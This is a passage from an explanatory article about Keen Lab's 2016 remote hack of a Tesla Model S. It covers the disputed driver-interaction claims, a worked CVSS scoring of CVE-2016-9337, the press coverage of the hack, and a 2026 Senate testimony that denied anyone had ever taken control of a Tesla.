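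Both accounts may be partly right. A car that had used Tesla Guest before could have joined the hotspot on its own, while the driver of any other car would have had to join it manually, as Tesla claimed. The risk to customers depended heavily on how many cars had saved the network and how often drivers left the browser open, but neither side has published those figures.

Weinmann and Schmotzle's later work on the "Tesla Service" network makes the lab's claim about automatic connection more plausible. According to The Drive, parked Teslas joined that network without any action by the driver. The researchers' attack did not need the browser. Schneier (2021), in *Tesla Remotely Hacked from a Drone*, quotes a summary saying that an attacker could unlock the doors and change the seat positions and the steering and acceleration modes, but could not drive the car. The attack involved a different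 network and later software, so it does not prove what happened in 2016.

Tesla's estimate also left out attacks over the mobile network. The researchers believed a phishing link could have brought a car to the lab's page, in which case an attacker would not have needed a hotspot. But the driver would have had to follow the link, so this route does not support the claim that the driver had to do nothing.

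### The US government's score

In December 2016, the US government's ICS-CERT, which later became part of CISA, published its own assessment as advisory ICSA-16-341-01. The advisory covers the gateway flaw, CVE-2016-9337, which ICS-CERT scored 6.8 out of 10. ICS-CERT knew of no public exploit for it and thought a working one would be difficult to make.

The score comes from version 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about a flaw, and each answer has a numerical weight in the CVSS specification. CISA published its answers with the score, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

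| Question | CISA's answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on a network | 0.85 |
| How complex is the attack? | High complexity | 0.44 |
| What access rights does the attacker need beforehand? | None | 0.85 |
| Does a user have to take part? | Yes | 0.62 |
| How badly does it affect confidentiality? | Not at all | 0 |
| How badly does it affect integrity, meaning protection from tampering? | Highly | 0.56 |
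| How badly does it affect availability, meaning whether the system works when needed? | Highly | 0.56 |

The formulas, from NIST's *CVSS v3 Equations*, combine the last three weights into an impact score and the first four into an exploitability score:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56)] = 5.18

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.62

The total is 6.8. If no user has to take part, the last exploitability weight rises from 0.62 to 0.85, which raises exploitability to 2.22 and the total to 7.4. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* labels scores from 4.0 to 6.9 "medium" and from 7.0 to 8.9 "high", so the higher total changes the label from medium to high.

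CISA's answer fits Keen Lab's account, although it seems to support Tesla. ITU's *Common vulnerability scoring system 3.0* (2016), which reproduces the specification, counts participation by a "user-initiated process" as user interaction, as well as participation by a user. A browser that the driver opened earlier could be such a process. CISA required only that the browser be running, even if it had been opened earlier, and did not mention joining a network manually or typing an address.

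Tesla's point about the hotspot is relevant instead to where the attacker can be. CISA chose the most remote option. ITU also describes an "adjacent" option, with a weight of 0.62, for attacks that work only from the same local network, such as shared Wi-Fi. An analyst who thought the attack needed a hotspot might have chosen that option.

| | A user has to take part | No user has to take part |
|---|---|---|
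| The attacker can be anywhere on a network | 6.8, medium | 7.4, high |
| The attacker must be on the same local network | 6.4, medium | 6.8, medium |

Someone who agreed with Tesla about the hotspot and with Keen Lab about the driver would therefore arrive at 6.8 again.

CISA also treated the damage as confined to the part of the system with the flaw, and this choice affects the score more. An analyst could argue that a flaw in the gateway also harms the brakes and other ECUs, which are separate computers. In that case the formula gives a score of 8.0, even if the attack requires a user to take part.

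None of these scores measures how likely an attack was. ITU tells analysts to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw, but finding this one took a skilled team months. Tesla could therefore be right that the risk to customers was very low even if the flaw deserved a "high" score.

Severity labels for the flaw vary between databases. INCIBE's *CVE-2016-9337* (2017) also gives it a score of 6.8 and rates it "medium", with a score of 4.0 under the older version 2 of the scoring system. VulDB's *Tesla Model S up to 7.0 Gateway ECU command injection* calls the same flaw "very critical". Its title misleadingly implies that 7.0 was the last affected version, although Keen Lab had tested the attack on version 7.1.

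### The press in September 2016

The news agencies focused on the fix. Reuters, in a story that Fortune carried, noted that Tesla had repaired its cars wirelessly, which saved owners a visit to a dealer. AFP's *Tesla fixes security in Model S after Chinese hack* presented the hack as a sign of the dangers of connected cars and reported that Tesla had "downplayed the risk".

AFP also linked the hack to self-driving cars. On the day Keen Lab published its video, the US government outlined standards that would require developers of self-driving technology to show that their cars were secure from hacking. SiliconANGLE wrote that the hack raised "serious security concerns" for self-driving vehicles. The concern was reasonable, even though Keen Lab had not attacked Tesla's driver assistance in this demonstration. A self-driving car also needs computers that can brake and steer, and its passengers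 may be less ready to take over.

Many headlines mentioned both the brakes and the distance. l33tdawg (2016) reposted one such story, *Chinese Hackers Control Tesla's Brakes From 12 Miles Away*, on a security news site. Business Insider's *Car hackers found a way to trigger a Tesla's brakes* included "from miles away" in its headline, and The Next Web's *Tesla races to issue security update after researchers hack its Model S* (2016) also gave the distance as 12 miles. The distance was real, but people who read only the headline could easily think that any Tesla within 12 miles was exposed.

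Some articles included the correction but still made the error. TechRadar's *Hackers take control of a Tesla on the road* said the hackers "didn't even have to be nearby", then quoted Tesla's statement that the car had to be near a malicious hotspot.

CNBC made the opposite mistake in a story that the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post also ran. The newspaper's version, *Chinese company hacks Tesla car remotely*, mentioned the hotspot in the subheading but stated as fact Tesla's disputed claim that the driver would have to connect to it and then use the browser.

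On 22 September, a commenter on a post by the security expert Schneier (2016) asked whether the researchers had prepared the car to accept their Wi-Fi network or could hack any Tesla this way. Greenberg's article partly answered the question several days later by describing the fake guest network.

The flaws were in the computers that gave access to the CAN bus, which is a network. SiliconANGLE wrongly located the security hole in the CAN bus itself, and Reuters incorrectly called the bus a computer system.

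Ars Technica came closer in its first report, which explained that the attackers had intercepted the browser's traffic through a malicious hotspot. Keen Lab had not yet released the details, so Ars Technica could not explain how the attackers got from the browser to the brakes. Greenberg's article in Wired explained that step and also reported the dispute over what the driver had to do.

Tesla took ten days to respond to Keen Lab's report, and Autoblog joked that owners could surely let someone else brake for them for a week and a half. The cars were vulnerable for longer than that because the flaws existed before the report, but nobody has published how long an attacker could have used the whole exploit chain.

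### Did the hack make Teslas safer?

Fred Lambert of Electrek wrote that Keen Lab's work had "made every Tesla on the road a little bit safer". An automotive reporter called him "Baghdad Bob" in response, after the Iraqi information minister who denied obvious defeats during the 2003 invasion. Lambert replied in Electrek that the flaws had been in the cars but were now gone.

The reporter presumably thought Lambert was presenting an embarrassment for Tesla as good news. It was both, because the hack showed that Tesla had left old, publicly known flaws in its cars, but the cars were safer once Tesla had fixed those flaws and introduced code signing. Lambert added the condition that researchers must find such flaws before criminals do.

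After Keen Lab's second hack, in 2017, Electrek distinguished this kind of attack from a "fleet-wide hack", in which someone takes over many cars at once. It advised owners to be careful about their internet connections and the sites they visited, but this advice is of little use if a car joins a malicious network by itself.

Li Qin (2019), in *腾讯科恩首次发布量产特斯拉安全研究结果*, an article about the lab's later work on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, presented Keen Lab as an old rival of the security firm Qihoo 360. Li described Liu Jianhao, not anyone at Keen Lab, as the first person in China to hack a Tesla. This is consistent with Qihoo 360's demonstration in 2014.

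### The 2026 Senate testimony

The hack came up again in public debate almost ten years later. On 4 February 2026, Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, testified at a US Senate hearing on self-driving cars, announced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026). Tesla wanted Congress to pass national rules for such cars.

According to the transcript *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel* (2026), Senator Andy Kim asked Moravy whether there had been any cyberattacks on Tesla's vehicles "that were able to access data, features or gain control". Moravy began by saying that more than ten years earlier, Musk had feared someone could take over a self-driving car and "do something nefarious". He said Tesla had worked since then to make sure this never happened.

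He then said that the controls for "go, stop, steer" were in a central layer that "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle", and that two people had to approve new firmware with separate keys. He told Kim that "the answer is quite simply no" to the question of whether anyone had "ever been able to take over control of our vehicles". He added that Tesla took part in hacking events and paid people to try to get into its cars.

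Kim had also asked about data and features, but Moravy answered only about control. The Waymo witness, Mauricio Peña, had answered a similar question about Waymo's cars with "Not that I'm aware of", which is easier to defend than Moravy's answer.

Tesla North's *Tesla to Senate* and Teslarati repeated Moravy's claim without challenging it. Electrek's *Tesla exec tells Congress ‘no one has ever’ taken control* called the claim false and cited the 2016 hack. It described the attack as coming "from 12 miles away" and, like many of the 2016 headlines, did not mention the hotspot.

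Electrek's main example was a 2017 hack by the researcher Jason Hughes, who got into the central server that Tesla used to communicate with its cars. He used the Summon feature from his home in North Carolina to move a car in California. Tesla paid him $50,000 and fixed the flaws overnight. His attack did not need a hotspot near the car, so it is a clearer counterexample than Keen Lab's.

Moravy may have meant that no criminal had ever taken over a Tesla. Kim had asked about "cyber attacks", Moravy had just mentioned nefarious uses, and he knew that Tesla paid researchers to break into its cars. Electrek accepted that there was no evidence of a malicious takeover. Tesla had made a similar distinction in 2019 in its reply to the lab's Autopilot research. According to the lab, Tesla said it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in that report.

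But Moravy said "anyone", and he did not mention that researchers had succeeded. A senator who did not know the history would reasonably have concluded that nobody had ever succeeded. Kim apparently concluded this, because he told the next witness that everyone wanted the answer to "continue to be no".

Moravy's answer is harder to read as a claim about present-day cars only. He described the protections in the present tense, but he said "ever" and began his account more than ten years earlier, before Keen Lab's hack. Synacktiv's 2023 attack on the Model 3 showed that Tesla's newer cars have also had serious flaws.

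Moravy could also have meant that nobody had taken over all the driving controls at once. Keen Lab did not steer or accelerate the car in 2016. But he listed "stop" among the protected controls, and the lab had remotely stopped a moving car. Li reports that the lab's researchers later took over a Model S's Autopilot computer and steered the car with a remote control.

The rule that two people must approve firmware does not support the claim either. The rule makes it harder for one dishonest employee, or a thief with one key, to sign malicious firmware, but in both 2017 and 2023 researchers installed firmware that Tesla had never signed.
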